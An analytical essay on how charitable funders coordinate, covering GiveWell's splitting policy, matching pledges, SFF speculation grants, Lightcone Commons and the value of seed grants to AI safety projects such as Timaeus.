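GiveWell's ideal solution is for Alice and Bob to be honest and pay half each. It had to improvise a version of this in 2014, when a donor revealed a plan to give $1 million to SCI, a charity that treats parasitic worm infections. GiveWell thought SCI should raise at most $6.3 million, while the donor would have supported a total of up to $8.3 million. If GiveWell had fully used this information, it would have recommended $1 million less from other people, and SCI would still have raised $6.3 million. If the donor had not revealed the plan until the end of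 the season, SCI would have raised $7.3 million. GiveWell set the target halfway between these two outcomes, at $6.8 million, so the gift added $500,000.

By being honest, this donor still lost half the effect of the gift. Another commenter, David Barry, preferred to weight the two positions by the money behind them, which gives a target of about $6.5 million. That is arguably fairer to GiveWell's other donors, but the honest donor would have lost even more, since the $1 million would have added only about $230,000.

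### Funging, matching and splitting

GiveWell could negotiate with one large donor but not with the thousands of individuals who followed its recommendations. In 2015 Holden Karnofsky, its co-founder, compared three policies that Good Ventures could adopt towards them:

- **Funging:** Good Ventures waits until individuals have given in December, then fills whatever gaps remain.
- **Matching:** Good Ventures gives $1 for every $1 that individuals give.
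- **Splitting:** Good Ventures decides on its fair share of each gap in advance and gives that much, whatever anyone else does.

Suppose a charity has a gap of $10 million and individuals give it $2 million.

| Policy | Good Ventures gives | Charity receives | Effect of another $1,000 from an individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funging | $8M | $10M | $0 |
| Matching | $2M | $4M | $2,000 |
| Splitting, with a 50% share | $5M | $7M | $1,000 |

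Funging looks best for the charity, but only as long as individuals keep giving $2 million. Karnofsky did not want a policy that appealed only to people who misunderstood it. Matching gives individuals a strong reason to donate, but it lets them decide how much Good Ventures spends and where. Good Ventures could easily end up giving too much to one charity and too little to another.

GiveWell chose splitting and set Good Ventures' share at 50%. This left individuals with a neutral incentive, and Good Ventures could still put more money into the gaps it thought most important. The drawback was that some gaps might go unfilled, like the $3 million in the example.

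The economist Nageeb Ali, of Pennsylvania State University, had not come across splitting before discussing it with Karnofsky. According to GiveWell's *A conversation with Professor S. Nageeb Ali, May 9, 2016* (2016), he considered it defensible because the large funder moves first, so the other donors know how much is left to give and nobody has to negotiate. Ali compared this with the "1/n rule", under which each of n people who cannot talk to one another does 1/n of the job.

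He also thought the damage from funging might take a couple of years to appear. In experiments, people respond slowly when incentives change but eventually work out what is in their interest. Ali knew of no research on GiveWell's exact problem, so this was an expert's informed opinion.

The notes from the conversation also describe a compromise in which Good Ventures would pay half of each gap, wait for individuals to give, and then pay half of whatever was left. In the example, it would add another $1.5 million, so the charity would receive $8.5 million. Another $1,000 from an individual would raise the total by $500.

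### What happens when the gap carries over

Karnofsky believed splitting avoided displacement. Carl Shulman, who was doing some consulting for GiveWell at the time, pointed out that this holds only within a single year. Suppose a donor gives $1,000 and any need the charity cannot meet this year remains next year. Next year's gap is then $1,000 smaller than it would have been, so Good Ventures' half is $500 smaller. The year after, the gap is still $500 smaller, so Good Ventures gives $250 less.

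After one year Good Ventures has taken back 50% of the gift's effect, after two years 75%, and after three years 87.5%. The charity is then only $125 better off. If the large funder's share is s, the displaced part of the gift after n years is:

Displaced share = 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

A more generous funder therefore displaces small gifts faster. With a share of 80%, it would displace 96% after two years.

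Most needs don't last forever, though. A district may get its nets from somewhere else, or a researcher may give up and take another job. Let x be the fraction of the unmet need that lapses each year. With a 50% split, the fraction of a gift that makes a lasting difference is 2x / (1 + x). Shulman's figures for a $100 gift fit this formula.

| Need that lapses each year | Lasting difference made by $100 |
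|---|---|
| 10% | $18 |
| 25% | $40 |
| 50% | $67 |

For a researcher who will leave the field next month unless they get a grant, x is close to 1 and splitting displaces almost nothing. An established organisation that wants a larger reserve will probably still want it next year, so x is small and a gift towards the reserve mostly saves the large funder money later. An early gift can also have the opposite effect if it helps a young organisation grow, leaving a larger gap to fill the following year.

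Shulman suspected that Good Ventures would eventually find better uses for the displaced money than mosquito nets, in which case B in the earlier formula is higher than A and displacement helps. But he objected to GiveWell telling donors that their gifts would not displace Good Ventures' money. He suggested that Good Ventures could split only the new part of each year's gap, or make up for the displacement with matching funds.

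### Whether Good Ventures should have filled the gaps

Splitting also looks odd for a foundation that had billions of dollars and could have paid for everything. In *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding*, the blogger Ben Hoffman wrote that Good Ventures should fund GiveWell's top charities completely, unless its last dollar would do more good elsewhere, in which case it should not fund them at all.

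Splitting the funding makes sense only if full funding would cause other donors to withdraw. Hoffman thought this reasoning treated other donors as opponents before they had done anything to deserve it. He argued that even if a fair division was the right goal, Good Ventures' fair share was probably above 80%, because it was so much larger than GiveWell's other donors. He also thought that leaving funding gaps open misled the public by suggesting that money for the best charities was scarce.

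Karnofsky replied that a share based on current giving would be too high, because GiveWell expected individual giving to grow over time, but more slowly if Good Ventures paid for everything. He considered 50% a plausible long-term share. He also rejected Hoffman's either-or choice, since Good Ventures fully funded some grants that it thought were much better than what its last dollar would fund. It held back when a grant was close to that level and other donors might react.

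Whether Good Ventures should have provided full funding depends mainly on what individual donors would do with their money if it left them nothing to fund. Karnofsky thought they would spend it on much less effective things, and that this loss would outweigh the small gain from Good Ventures' extra spending. He said this was a guess. If donors would look for promising projects that nobody had examined yet, full funding would have been the better policy. That is more plausible for AI safety donors who already follow the field closely than for somebody who picked a malaria charity from a list.

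Hoffman was more worried that large funders discourage other people from looking into giving opportunities. He knew of several people who had been reluctant to investigate one because they feared getting in Open Philanthropy's way. He proposed that Open Philanthropy publish lists of what it was investigating, what it had dropped and what it planned to look at next. This would take little effort and would also help with the giver's dilemma, since Alice has less reason to wait if she knows that Bob has already said no.

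### Funder chicken in AI safety

Professional funders can also wait for one another, which Manifund (2026) calls "funder chicken". Lightcone Commons explains that investors in companies want to be first because they get more shares for each dollar. Donors get nothing extra for going first, so they would all rather go last.

One commenter on Manifund's post recalled reading that SFF's evaluators were less likely to fund a project if they expected Coefficient Giving to pay for it. This makes sense for an evaluator who wants to avoid displacing another donor's money. But if Coefficient's staff reason the same way about SFF, the project gets no money from either, or gets it months late.

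AI safety has so few large funders that they can call one another, which GiveWell could not do with its individual donors. But they also disagree more about what else is worth funding, and the payoff table shows that waiting is attractive because of this disagreement. Tallinn's evaluators and Coefficient's grantmakers may agree that a project is worth funding and still each prefer to save their own money for work the other would never support.

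### The Long-Term Future Fund match

In 2023 Open Philanthropy tried matching. It had been paying a large part of the budgets of the LTFF and its sister fund, the EA Infrastructure Fund, and some people held senior roles at both Open Philanthropy and the funds. After the collapse of the FTX Future Fund, both sides wanted more independence. calebp, writing for EA Funds, announced that Open Philanthropy would replace its fixed grant with a match on these terms:

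- It would give $2 for every $1 that other donors gave.
- It would pay up to $3.5 million to each fund, so $1.75 million in donations would claim the full amount.
- The offer would last six months, until the end of January 2024.
- It would not match funders who gave the two funds more than $5 million a year between them, or who seemed to give the wider field more than $20 million a year.

The last condition was meant to stop the funds from replacing one dominant donor with another. Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy also warned donors not to read the match as a strong endorsement. She wanted it to amplify the views of people who had judged the funds for themselves.

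The LTFF had claimed its full $3.5 million by 21 December 2023. EA Funds had forecast that the fund would receive $720,000 in donations over the six months, but it received about $1.75 million in roughly five. The Infrastructure Fund had claimed only $1.3 million by then, and EA Funds expected it to miss the maximum. The match probably helped the LTFF, but EA Funds was also telling donors that the fund was unusually short of money, so it is impossible to say how much of the increase came from the match.

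Zabel said openly that the matching money would otherwise probably have gone to other grantmaking projects in the same area. With d at −2, the earlier formula gives a donor's dollar a value of 3 × A − 2 × B. If A is 1 and B is 0.9, that is 1.2, compared with the 3 that a two-for-one match seems to offer. If A and B are equal, the match adds nothing. EA Funds gave similar advice in December, when it suggested the Infrastructure Fund to donors who thought either fund was a better use of money than Open Philanthropy's next dollar.

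As with PIBBSS's pledge, a gift brings in extra money only if other donors would leave part of the match unclaimed. Once the LTFF was clearly going to reach $3.5 million, further gifts to it no longer brought in extra money. The Infrastructure Fund still had $2.2 million of its match unclaimed, so another $1,000 brought in $2,000.

### SFF's matching pledges

SFF introduced matching pledges in its 2025 round. Tallinn promised $8.83 million to 29 applicants on condition that they raised money elsewhere, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund. This was about a quarter of everything the round recommended. A pledge works as follows:

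1. The applicant chooses a matching rate between 0.25 and 4, a deadline, and the amount it hopes to raise from other donors. It can also ask for a basic grant that does not depend on matching.
2. SFF's allocation program gives extra weight to applicants that accept a pledge.
3. The recommended money goes first to the basic grant, then to the pledge, and then to a further ordinary grant if any is left.
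4. The applicant sends SFF proof of its donations each quarter and receives the matching money, provided that it comes to at least $10,000.

In an example from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, an institute asks for a basic grant of $35,000 and hopes to raise another $50,000, with $2 pledged for every $1 it raises, so the largest possible pledge is $100,000. If the recommendations in the round total $100,000, the institute gets $35,000 outright and a pledge of $65,000. It must then raise $32,500 to claim the whole pledge.

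This reverses the incentive for a donor who would otherwise wait for SFF to pay, because waiting too long could cost the institute Tallinn's money. But SFF does not require the pledge to have caused the donation. A gift counts even if the donor promised it before SFF announced the pledge, as long as the money arrives afterwards, and donors need not know about the pledge. At least one donor to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs Lightcone Commons, found out only later that SFF had partly matched the gift.

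This is a particular problem at low rates. FAR.AI chose a rate of 0.25, so it needed about $2.9 million from others to claim its $719,000. Its funders had committed more than $30 million in 2025. If a tenth of that came from eligible donors and arrived between the announcement and the deadline, FAR.AI could claim the full pledge without finding any new donors. Yet a low rate earns an applicant more extra weight, because each of Tallinn's dollars appears to bring in four others. SFF's outline of the calculation allows for the chance that an applicant won't raise enough, but doesn't mention the chance that the money would have come anyway.

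MIRI had the largest pledge, $1.6 million from SFF. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), it claimed the full amount and raised $1,802,437 from about 350 donors in its first fundraiser in six years. It received only $514,853 of these donations before 25 December. The other $1,287,584 arrived in the last week of the year, including $582,427 on 31 December, the day the pledge expired.

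The deadline may have prompted people to give, although American charities often receive a lot of money in the last days of December because of tax rules. MIRI raised about $200,000 more than it needed to claim the match. Its donors together brought in $1.6 million from Tallinn. No single donor who gave less than $200,000 affected that sum, though none of them could have known this at the time.

The fundraiser still fell well short of its $6 million goal. In January an anonymous donor gave the $2.9 million needed to reach it, and Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million soon afterwards. A donor who completes a fundraising goal is in effect following the funging policy. If the December donors had given $100,000 less, the anonymous donor might have given more to make up the difference. Tallinn's pledge gave small donors a reason not to wait, but a larger donor could still wait to see how much they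 all gave.

### Paying back whoever goes first

SFF's speculation grants, the quick grants that people with budgets from SFF can approve between rounds, address the problem more directly. They repay the person who moves first. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program* explains the rules with an example:

1. A speculator with a budget of $200,000 recommends $50,000 for an institute. SFF pays it, and the speculator has $150,000 left.
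2. The next full round decides how much the institute should get in total. SFF subtracts the $50,000 it has already paid. If the round recommends $120,000, the institute receives another $70,000. If the round recommends $30,000, the institute receives nothing more but keeps the $50,000.
3. The round's recommenders also judge how good the early grant was compared with the best dollar in the round. Suppose they decide that the $50,000 did as much good as $33,000 spent at that highest level.
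4. Tallinn decides how much to put into rewarding speculators. If he chooses three times the total value of their grants, this speculator gets back 3 × $33,000 = $99,000, and now has $249,000.

With the same multiplier, a grant that the recommenders valued at only $10,000 would return $30,000 and leave the speculator with $180,000. The speculator breaks even if they value the grant at about $16,700. Good early grants therefore increase a speculator's influence, and a speculator gains nothing by leaving an excellent project for the main round to fund. Speculators only recommend how SFF should spend the money, which never belongs to them.

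Because of this subtraction, a speculation grant replaces later SFF money dollar for dollar, up to the amount the round recommends. The project gains time and certainty. It may also gain a place in the round, because SFF guarantees consideration only to applicants that have received a speculation grant. In 2025 The Future Society, which works on AI policy, received $10,000 as a speculation grant and then a total recommendation of $336,000.

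The round mostly agreed with the early judgements that year. It endorsed $6.15 million of the speculation grants SFF had already paid, and only $0.59 million exceeded what it recommended for the same organisations. The $0.59 million leaves out speculation grants to applicants that the round did not recommend at all, so the true excess was probably larger.

The system rewards speculators for predicting what SFF's recommenders will like, which may differ from what turns out to matter. A speculator who believes in an unpopular idea can still fund it, but will probably lose budget by doing so. Tallinn can also shrink everyone's budget by setting a lower multiplier.

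Repayment also happens only within SFF. If a regrantor on Manifund pays for a project that Coefficient would have funded a few months later, the regrantor doesn't get the money back. A commenter on Manifund's post suggested that large funders should repay it. If a small funder gives a project $50,000 and Coefficient later gives it $500,000, then $50,000 of that would go to the small funder. The small funder would then want to back projects that Coefficient was likely to support, since it would get its money back. The commenter thought this would be useful if small funders are faster and do more good with each dollar. Coefficient would have to give up some control, because the small funder would decide where the repaid money went next.

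### Splitting the bill

Lightcone Commons tries to get several funders to reveal their plans at the same time. It expected to distribute about $20 million in its first round, which it has now completed. In the earlier example, one funder would take a project to $100,000 and another would take it to $150,000. Suppose the first brings $8 million to the round and the second only $2 million:

1. The larger funder pays $80,000 of the first $100,000 and the smaller one pays $20,000, in proportion to their budgets. The last $50,000 brings the smaller funder's contribution to $70,000.
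2. If anybody changes their budget or ranking, the others can respond. The round ends only when every funder has approved the result.
3. Funders then have two months to pay, and the platform bars anyone who doesn't.

Lightcone Commons also repays early grants. If someone with a budget for quick grants has already given a project $10,000, the first $10,000 of the project's grant from the round goes back into that budget. Lightcone Commons has dropped SFF's special treatment of matching pledges, so evaluators must decide for themselves whether a pledge makes a grant more worthwhile.

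A funder can still gain by hiding its interest. If the larger funder leaves the project off its list, the smaller one may pay the full $150,000. The project loses nothing and the larger funder saves $80,000, but the smaller funder has less for everything else. Zvi, who was an evaluator in the first round, accepts that people can game the system somewhat, but thinks they can't do it without being obvious. Funders can normally see one another's rankings, and they will meet again in three months. These checks work best against a funder that doesn't do what it said it would, and less well against one that truthfully says it has found something better.

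The rule also measures a funder by the money it brings to the round. A funder who gives away $1 billion a year but brings $2 million pays the same share as one who has only $2 million to give. A funder can therefore lower its share of every grant by bringing less, as long as the others continue to pay. Lightcone Commons describes its rule as good enough rather than perfect, which seems fair, since the alternative is often no agreement. Funders pay a fee of up to 5% for this, which is at most $7,500 on the $150,000 grant.

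The platform is open only to people who give away at least $100,000 a year, and it gives smaller donors a new reason to wait. If a donor gives a project $5,000 before the round closes, evaluators may count the money and recommend $5,000 less. If the donor waits until the funders have committed, the project gets the $5,000 on top of their grant. Even then, Shulman's argument applies, because the next round begins almost immediately and its funders no longer have to pay for needs that the $5,000 has already met.

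## What small speculative projects offer a donor

A seed grant, the first outside money a project receives, can fund a chance of a very large success, let the project start earlier, or produce information that helps later funders decide. Supporters of small speculative projects often claim all three benefits for the same grant, but a grant can easily provide one without the others.

### A small chance of a large success

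Suppose a donor has $25,000. A reliable training programme has a 90% chance of doing 10 units of good with that money, an average of 9 units. A speculative project has a 5% chance of doing 300 units and otherwise does nothing, an average of 15. The speculative project is the better choice, even though it will almost certainly fail.

This result depends heavily on the 5% chance of success, which is a guess, as are the 300 units. At 3% the two grants are equally good, and at 2% the speculative one is worth only 6 units. Nobody can tell a 5% chance from a 2% chance by reading a proposal, and donors learn the difference only slowly from experience. A donor who makes 20 such grants has a 36% chance of seeing no success if the true rate is 5%, and a 67% chance if it is 2%.

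The calculation also assumes that the successes would not have happened without the donor, but other funders may have been willing to fund the projects most likely to succeed. If another funder would have paid for 80% of the eventual successes four months later, the donor causes one success per hundred grants instead of five. That is worth 3 units, plus about 0.4 for what the other funder does with the money it saves. The rest of the grant's value comes from funding the other successes four months earlier. For the speculative grant to match the training programme, each of those months would have to be worth about 12% of a success's total value.

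A small project can produce valuable information even if it fails. Suppose a large funder is considering spending $1 million on research that has a 20% chance of doing three times as much good as its usual grants, and otherwise does none. On average the research would do 60% as much good as those grants, so the funder declines. If a $50,000 pilot could show in advance whether the research will work, the funder could pay for the research only if it will. The $1 million would then do as much good as $3 million in usual grants, a gain of $2 million. Since there is a 20% chance of this, the average gain is worth $400,000 in usual grants, before subtracting the cost of the pilot. This assumes that the pilot gives a clear result and that the people running it report bad news, which they may be reluctant to do if they need more money.

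### How Timaeus grew

Timaeus studies how structure forms inside a neural network during training, an approach called developmental interpretability. In 2023 its founders asked for six months of funding to find out whether the approach was workable. Hubinger, Kidd, Weinberg and a fourth regrantor, Marcus Abramovitch, together gave them $143,200. The table lists the main grants that followed, mostly as reported by Manifund.

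| When | Funder | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Four Manifund regrantors | $143,200 |
| Autumn 2023 | SFF and Lightspeed Grants | $455,400 |
| 2024 | Donors on Manifund, for a second project | $80,680 |
| 2025 | Coefficient Giving | $2 million and $1.5 million |
| July 2026 | Coefficient Giving, to Resolution | Up to $160 million |

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) lists $426,000 for Timaeus from its own round and $29,400 from Lightspeed, a separate programme whose largest funder was also Tallinn. Good Ventures' *Timaeus — Operating Expenses* (2025) records $1,557,000 in January 2025, which is probably the smaller of the two Coefficient sums. In June 2026 Timaeus announced it was merging into Resolution, a new nonprofit for alignment research. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) quotes Coefficient's chief executive calling the Resolution grant "our biggest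 AI technical safety grant yet".

The regrantors probably sped Timaeus up by a few months rather than making it possible. In their original Manifund proposal, the founders wrote that they had secured no other money but had already applied to SFF and Lightspeed for a somewhat broader project. Both approved funding that autumn. In 2025 Manifund acknowledged that Timaeus would probably have received this money anyway, though it was not guaranteed.

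Jesse Hoogland, the co-founder, says the early money let the team start months sooner. He is also "pretty sure" that it played a significant role in getting the SFF grant, because other funders could see who was backing the work and why. He knows the history better than anyone, but he was also thanking a funder. SFF also had some contact with the founders independently, since it gave $20,000 to the organisers of the conference that produced their research plan.

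If the early money raised the chance of SFF's support from 70% to 90%, the regrantors would deserve credit for a fifth of whatever depended on that support, as well as for saving time. Only SFF's recommenders could say whether the public endorsement influenced them this much.

Manifund argues that months alone are very valuable. It cites a forecast called AI 2040, in which the leading AI company is only three months ahead when it fully automates its research. But a project that starts three months early doesn't necessarily finish three months early. Timaeus later had to find staff, computing power and more money, and a delay in finding any of these could have cancelled out the head start. The months matter most if all the later work had to wait for the early results.

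### Testing the 53-fold return

Manifund has estimated what the regrantors' money would be worth if Timaeus had been a company and they had bought shares in it. It did so in four steps:

1. Credit Timaeus with 20% of Resolution's $160 million, which is $32 million.
2. Add up what Timaeus raised in 2023, which Manifund puts at $599,700.
3. Divide the first figure by the second to get a return of about 53 times.
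4. Multiply the regrantors' $143,000 by 53 to get $7.6 million.

By this measure, one grant more than repaid the $5.2 million that Manifund's regranting programme had cost since it began. Manifund says it treated each year's funding as one round and assumed that Timaeus sold the same share of its "impact equity" every year.

Crediting Timaeus with 20% is arguably cautious, because four of the seven founders Resolution lists came from Timaeus. Manifund thought Timaeus accounted for about half the founding team's weight, but allowed that Coefficient might have been mainly backing Geoffrey Irving, who came from the UK AI Security Institute.

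Other choices favour a high figure. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, only $108 million is a base grant. The other $52 million depends on hiring and on how much computing power the organisation needs. Manifund also leaves out dilution. When a company sells new shares, its early investors own a smaller part of it. If Timaeus had sold 20% of itself in each of 2024, 2025 and 2026, the 2023 investors would have kept only 51% of their original stake.

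| Assumptions | Return | Value of the regrantors' $143,200 |
|---|---|---|
| Manifund's | 53 times | $7.6M |
| Only the $108M base grant | 36 times | $5.2M |
| Dilution of 20% in each later year | 27 times | $3.9M |
| Base grant only, with dilution | 18 times | $2.6M |
| Timaeus credited with half of the $160M | 133 times | $19.1M |

The return is large in every row, but in some rows this one grant does not repay the whole programme. A more serious problem is that Manifund measures the money raised by Timaeus's successor, Resolution, instead of the good it did. If Resolution needed to raise only half as much to do the same research, its early donors would appear half as successful.

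Coefficient would also have spent the $160 million on something else. If Resolution does 10% more good with it than Coefficient's next best option would have done, the gain is worth $16 million, and the return on the 2023 money falls from 53 to about 5. If there was also an 80% chance that Timaeus would have reached the same point without the regrantors, the return on their share is about 1. These percentages are guesses, and they leave out Timaeus's own research and the value of the months. But they show how a grant with a 53-fold return could still be an ordinary one.

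Manifund's method also doesn't account for who gave first. It treats 2023 as one round, so SFF's autumn money earns the same 53-fold return as the regrantors' August money. The figure is therefore weak support for Manifund's main point, that the timing of a gift can matter more than its target.

Manifund also singled out Timaeus after seeing how its grants turned out. A donor to the regranting programme today funds all of its grants, not only the one that will turn out best. If every other grant had achieved nothing, the whole programme would have returned about 1.5 times the money spent, by Manifund's own figures. Manifund also estimates a tenfold return on $335,000 for Apollo Research, which had already received $2 million from Open Philanthropy and SFF.

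Manifund repeated the 53-fold figure in a fundraising appeal for its 2026 regranting programme. It argued that a few successes can prove the value of such a programme because rare successes do most of the good. That is reasonable if the successes are large enough and would not have happened otherwise, but the evidence that Timaeus meets the second condition is weak.

A much smaller grant from the same appeal is more convincing. In October 2023 Joel Becker gave $7,200 to Rob Long, who studies whether AI systems could be conscious. The money let Long spend five weeks on research instead of applying for jobs. A year later he founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million and tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 for signs relevant to its welfare. Long might have returned to the subject anyway, but there is no sign that a larger grant was already on its way.

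### Looking for the failures

The six successes cited in Manifund's appeal cost about $741,000, or 14% of the money it had regranted. The results of the rest are much harder to find. Manifund lists 331 grants to 201 projects and gives the regrantors' reasons for many of the larger grants, but it doesn't record how the projects turned out.

Manifund's 2025 review also discusses three grants that it considered poor fits for regranting:

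- $200,000 to Epoch AI for a confidential benchmark, a test of AI models' abilities
- $250,000 from Dan Hendrycks to a publication run by the Center for AI Safety, which he directs
- $100,000 to SaferAI, a French group that works on managing AI risks and was growing quickly

These are all large grants to organisations that already had other funders, not small speculative projects that failed. Manifund mostly objected that regrantors added little by supporting them. Hendrycks disputed his grant's inclusion, and Adam Gleave, who had recommended the SaferAI grant, stood by it.

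Nanda and Kidd helped to fund the 2024 review of AI safety research. This was the most disappointing small grant in the grant review, though it is listed among the successes. The research review got about half as many votes on the forum LessWrong as the previous year's edition, and the glossy version planned for policymakers never appeared. Manifund still endorsed the grant, but Nanda was less sure that it had been a particularly good one.

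Regranting isn't always speculative. About half of the 146 grants Manifund lists from April 2025 to June 2026 were for roughly $5,000 or less, but a quarter of the money went to two fairly established organisations, Forethought, which studies the transition to very advanced AI, and Lightcone Infrastructure. A donor who gives to a regrantor to support untested projects should check the regrantor's past grants.

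Timaeus has published an unusually frank account of its own second project. It asked donors on Manifund for $670,000 and received $80,680. In August 2026 Hoogland added a final report to Timaeus' *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, covering the four studies it had proposed:

| Proposed study | What happened |
|---|---|
| Tests based on understanding a model's internal structure | Unpublished, though some ideas went into a later paper |
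| Detecting hidden "backdoor" behaviour | Timaeus built no detector, but other researchers completed a similar project |
| Why training favours simple solutions, and how that relates to deception | A position paper, then further research |
| How long prompts can override safety training | Not done |

Timaeus had only 12% of the money it wanted, so it could not have done everything it promised. Its priorities also changed as it learned more, which is normal in research. But a donor would call the project mostly a failure if they judged it by its original promises, and a success if they judged it by Timaeus's later growth. Anyone keeping a record of small grants has to decide which of these to measure.

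Following every grant from a given period is one way to avoid choosing only the successes. Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, investigated the LTFF's early recipients using public information. He contacted few people because contacting more would have taken much more work. This approach can easily miss private results, such as a researcher learning that an idea was hopeless and moving on to a better one.

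Failures are also hard to find for social reasons. Trazzi (2025), in *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, asked whether there were any public estimates of how cost-effective different AI safety charities are. Austin Chen guessed in reply that there were so few because the field is close-knit, so publishing criticism takes a thick skin and people share opinions by word of mouth instead. A newcomer with no contacts will hear about Timaeus long before hearing about a project that quietly stopped.

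### What the next small grant looks like

A donor needs to know about the next small grant, but even a complete record of past grants would describe only the average one. In August 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund tried to describe that next grant. In the year to March 2023 the fund had received 878 applications and made 263 grants, averaging about $34,600. Its managers scored applications from −5 to +5, and raised the threshold for funding when money was short.

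The fund combined real applications into fictional ones to show what it would pay for at different budgets. Each row below gives one example of what a larger budget would add.

| Budget for six months | Example of an added grant |
|---|---|
| $100,000 | $55,000 for a highly recommended computer science graduate to study new ways in which AI models fail |
| $1 million | $7,500 for a physics PhD student to move into AI safety |
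| $5 million | $75,000 for a recent master's graduate to work with a senior researcher on safety tests |
| $7.5 million | $85,000 for a computer scientist to try theoretical research, after an earlier grant produced little |
| $10 million | $2,000 for a student to present a paper that the managers don't consider very important |

The threshold in August 2023 was 2.9, between the $1 million and $5 million rows. Manifund's best grants are therefore a poor guide to what another dollar would have bought at the LTFF. The managers warned that donors sometimes wrongly assume their money funds a charity's average work, or even its best.

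A later list from the Long-Term Future Fund describes nine applications, for $6,000 to $175,000, that the fund narrowly accepted or rejected. Many applicants had already published research or advised governments. The smallest request came from a researcher with a full-time job in industry who wanted to spend weekends replacing parts of a language model with readable programs. These examples look stronger than the borderline ones from 2023, though the fund chose and rewrote them for an appeal to donors.

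Donors can also use forecasts to judge open proposals. In 2026 FutureSearch, a company that makes an AI forecasting tool, used it to assess 18 AI safety projects that were seeking funding. For each one, the tool estimated the chance that by the end of 2028 outsiders would rely on the project's new work in some public way that took money or effort, such as adopting its methods or citing it in official policy. It made separate estimates for a donor who gave nothing, part of the request or all of it. The estimate for giving nothing includes the chance that somebody else pays, so the difference between it and the other estimates should already allow for displacement.

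| Project | Full request | Chance if the donor gives nothing | Chance if the donor gives it all | Gain per $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Camp | $50,000 | 16% | 26% | 20 points |
| Abram Demski's theoretical research | $144,000 | 22% | 33% | 7.6 points |
| Thane Ruthenis's research on world-models | $200,000 | 21% | 34% | 6.5 points |
| ControlAI, a campaign group | $1 million | 39% | 70% | 3.1 points |
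| Timaeus | $589,000 | 46% | 49% | 0.5 points |
| Forethought | $2.9 million | 12% | 21% | 0.3 points |

By this measure, the smallest requests gain the most per dollar, although all three small projects are still more likely to fail than succeed. Timaeus gains almost nothing, which makes sense because it was already merging into Resolution. The first $143,200 Timaeus received and the next $589,000 are very different opportunities for a donor.

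Each project had its own test of success, so the last column does not rank the projects by value. Two outside groups adopting work from AI Safety Camp may matter much less than two governments acting on Forethought's research. The forecasts are also unproven until 2028, and the person who published them works for FutureSearch. The forecasts are most useful for comparing what a small gift and a large gift would change at the same project.

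### Why has nobody else funded it?

A project that large funders have turned down is probably weaker than one they have never considered. Grantmakers call this adverse selection. *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* relates it to the "winner's curse". If a donor rates a project more highly than other funders do, that is evidence that the donor is overrating it.

The size of this effect depends on whether anyone has evaluated the project. Suppose again that 5% of speculative projects would be large successes, and that a big funder approves 70% of those and 20% of the others. A project it has rejected has only a 1.9% chance of success, below the 3% that the speculative grant needed in the earlier example. But if the funder has seen only half of all projects, an unfunded project that it may or may not have seen has a 3.7% chance, and the grant is still worth making.

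Linch (2023), in *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking*, described why the LTFF and other funders had rejected some promising-sounding applications. Linch, who worked part-time on the LTFF's grants, disguised the details. The reasons included:

- The applicant had received an earlier grant and produced mediocre results, or none at all.
- An outside scientist said that a supposedly new line of research was already common in its field.
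- The proposal looked no different from ordinary work on making AI more capable.
- There was credible evidence of serious misconduct, such as plagiarism or faked data.

An outsider would struggle to discover most of these from a public proposal. Some donors had told an LTFF manager that they funded projects because they expected the LTFF to take longer to fund them. The manager found that the LTFF had already rejected several of those projects.

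But Linch also gives an example where caution was a mistake. Another grantmaker funded an applicant without investigating some minor concerns about their past, and as far as Linch could tell, none proved justified. Linch adds that most rejections happen because a funder thinks the likely results don't justify the cost, and that assuming every unfunded project is bad would also be risky.

A good project might also lack money because large funders have not had time to look at it, have never heard of it, or found it too small to justify an investigation. A $7,200 grant for five weeks of somebody's time would be far below the minimum at Longview or Coefficient's Project Tailwind. A project that first appears through a regrantor's private contacts is also less likely to have been rejected before than one that has been advertising for money for a year.

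Funders can also reject or avoid a project for reasons largely unrelated to its quality. When Becker recommended ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, he said philanthropists were afraid of the subject because they lacked expertise and saw political risks. ChinaTalk was running on $35,000 a year. Manifund regrantors gave it about $38,000, its first outside funding, and it now has five full-time staff. SaferAI could not accept Open Philanthropy's money, so donors could learn nothing about its work from the lack of an Open Philanthropy grant.

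Some projects are rejected only because of how a funder combines its staff's opinions. If three LTFF managers had scored a project 5, 2 and 1 in August 2023, its average of 2.7 would have fallen short of the 2.9 funding threshold, even though 5 is the top score. The S-process might well have funded the same project. A donor who trusts the manager who gave the 5 more than the other two has good reason to disagree with the rejection.

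The obvious way to tell these cases apart is to ask the other funders. Chen said in August 2023 that Manifund had done this for about two of its first 20 grants. He thought it was worthwhile for grants above $50,000, but that for smaller ones the delay and interruptions could outweigh the benefit. The LTFF and one team at Open Philanthropy had been sharing information for about a year, though data protection rules prevented them from discussing most applicants.

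Sharing opinions also has drawbacks. One commenter on Linch's post objected that private judgements about an applicant could spread among funders without the applicant hearing them. Sharing them could also make several rejections look like independent evidence when they all came from one person's impression. Asking a funder what it found is therefore more useful than asking whether it said no. Evidence of faked data should worry every donor, but a rejection because "we weren't excited about the topic" needn't worry a donor who is excited about it.

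### The cost of choosing

The cost of making a grant includes the time spent assessing rejected applications. If each application takes five hours to assess and an assessor's time is worth $100 an hour, the LTFF's 878 applications and 263 grants imply an assessment cost of about $1,700 per grant, or 5% of the average grant. The 2026 round of grantmaking.ai had 581 applications for 33 grants, so the same assumptions give $8,800 per grant, or 29%.

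A regrantor can avoid most of this by funding people they already know, but may then know too little about other applicants to tell whether those were the best people to fund.

Estimates of a project's value also have to be redone, and one may be out of date before many donors have used it. In the comments on Trazzi's question, Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy pointed out that research areas such as interpretability can go in and out of fashion within a few years.

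### Projects that do harm

Chen compared funding speculative projects to investing in start-ups, where one huge success can make up for 99 failures. Jeff Kaufman, another commenter on Linch's post, replied that an investor can lose only the money invested, while a charitable project can leave the world worse off. For example, a project might pay someone to campaign so badly that they put people off, or to publish dangerous information.

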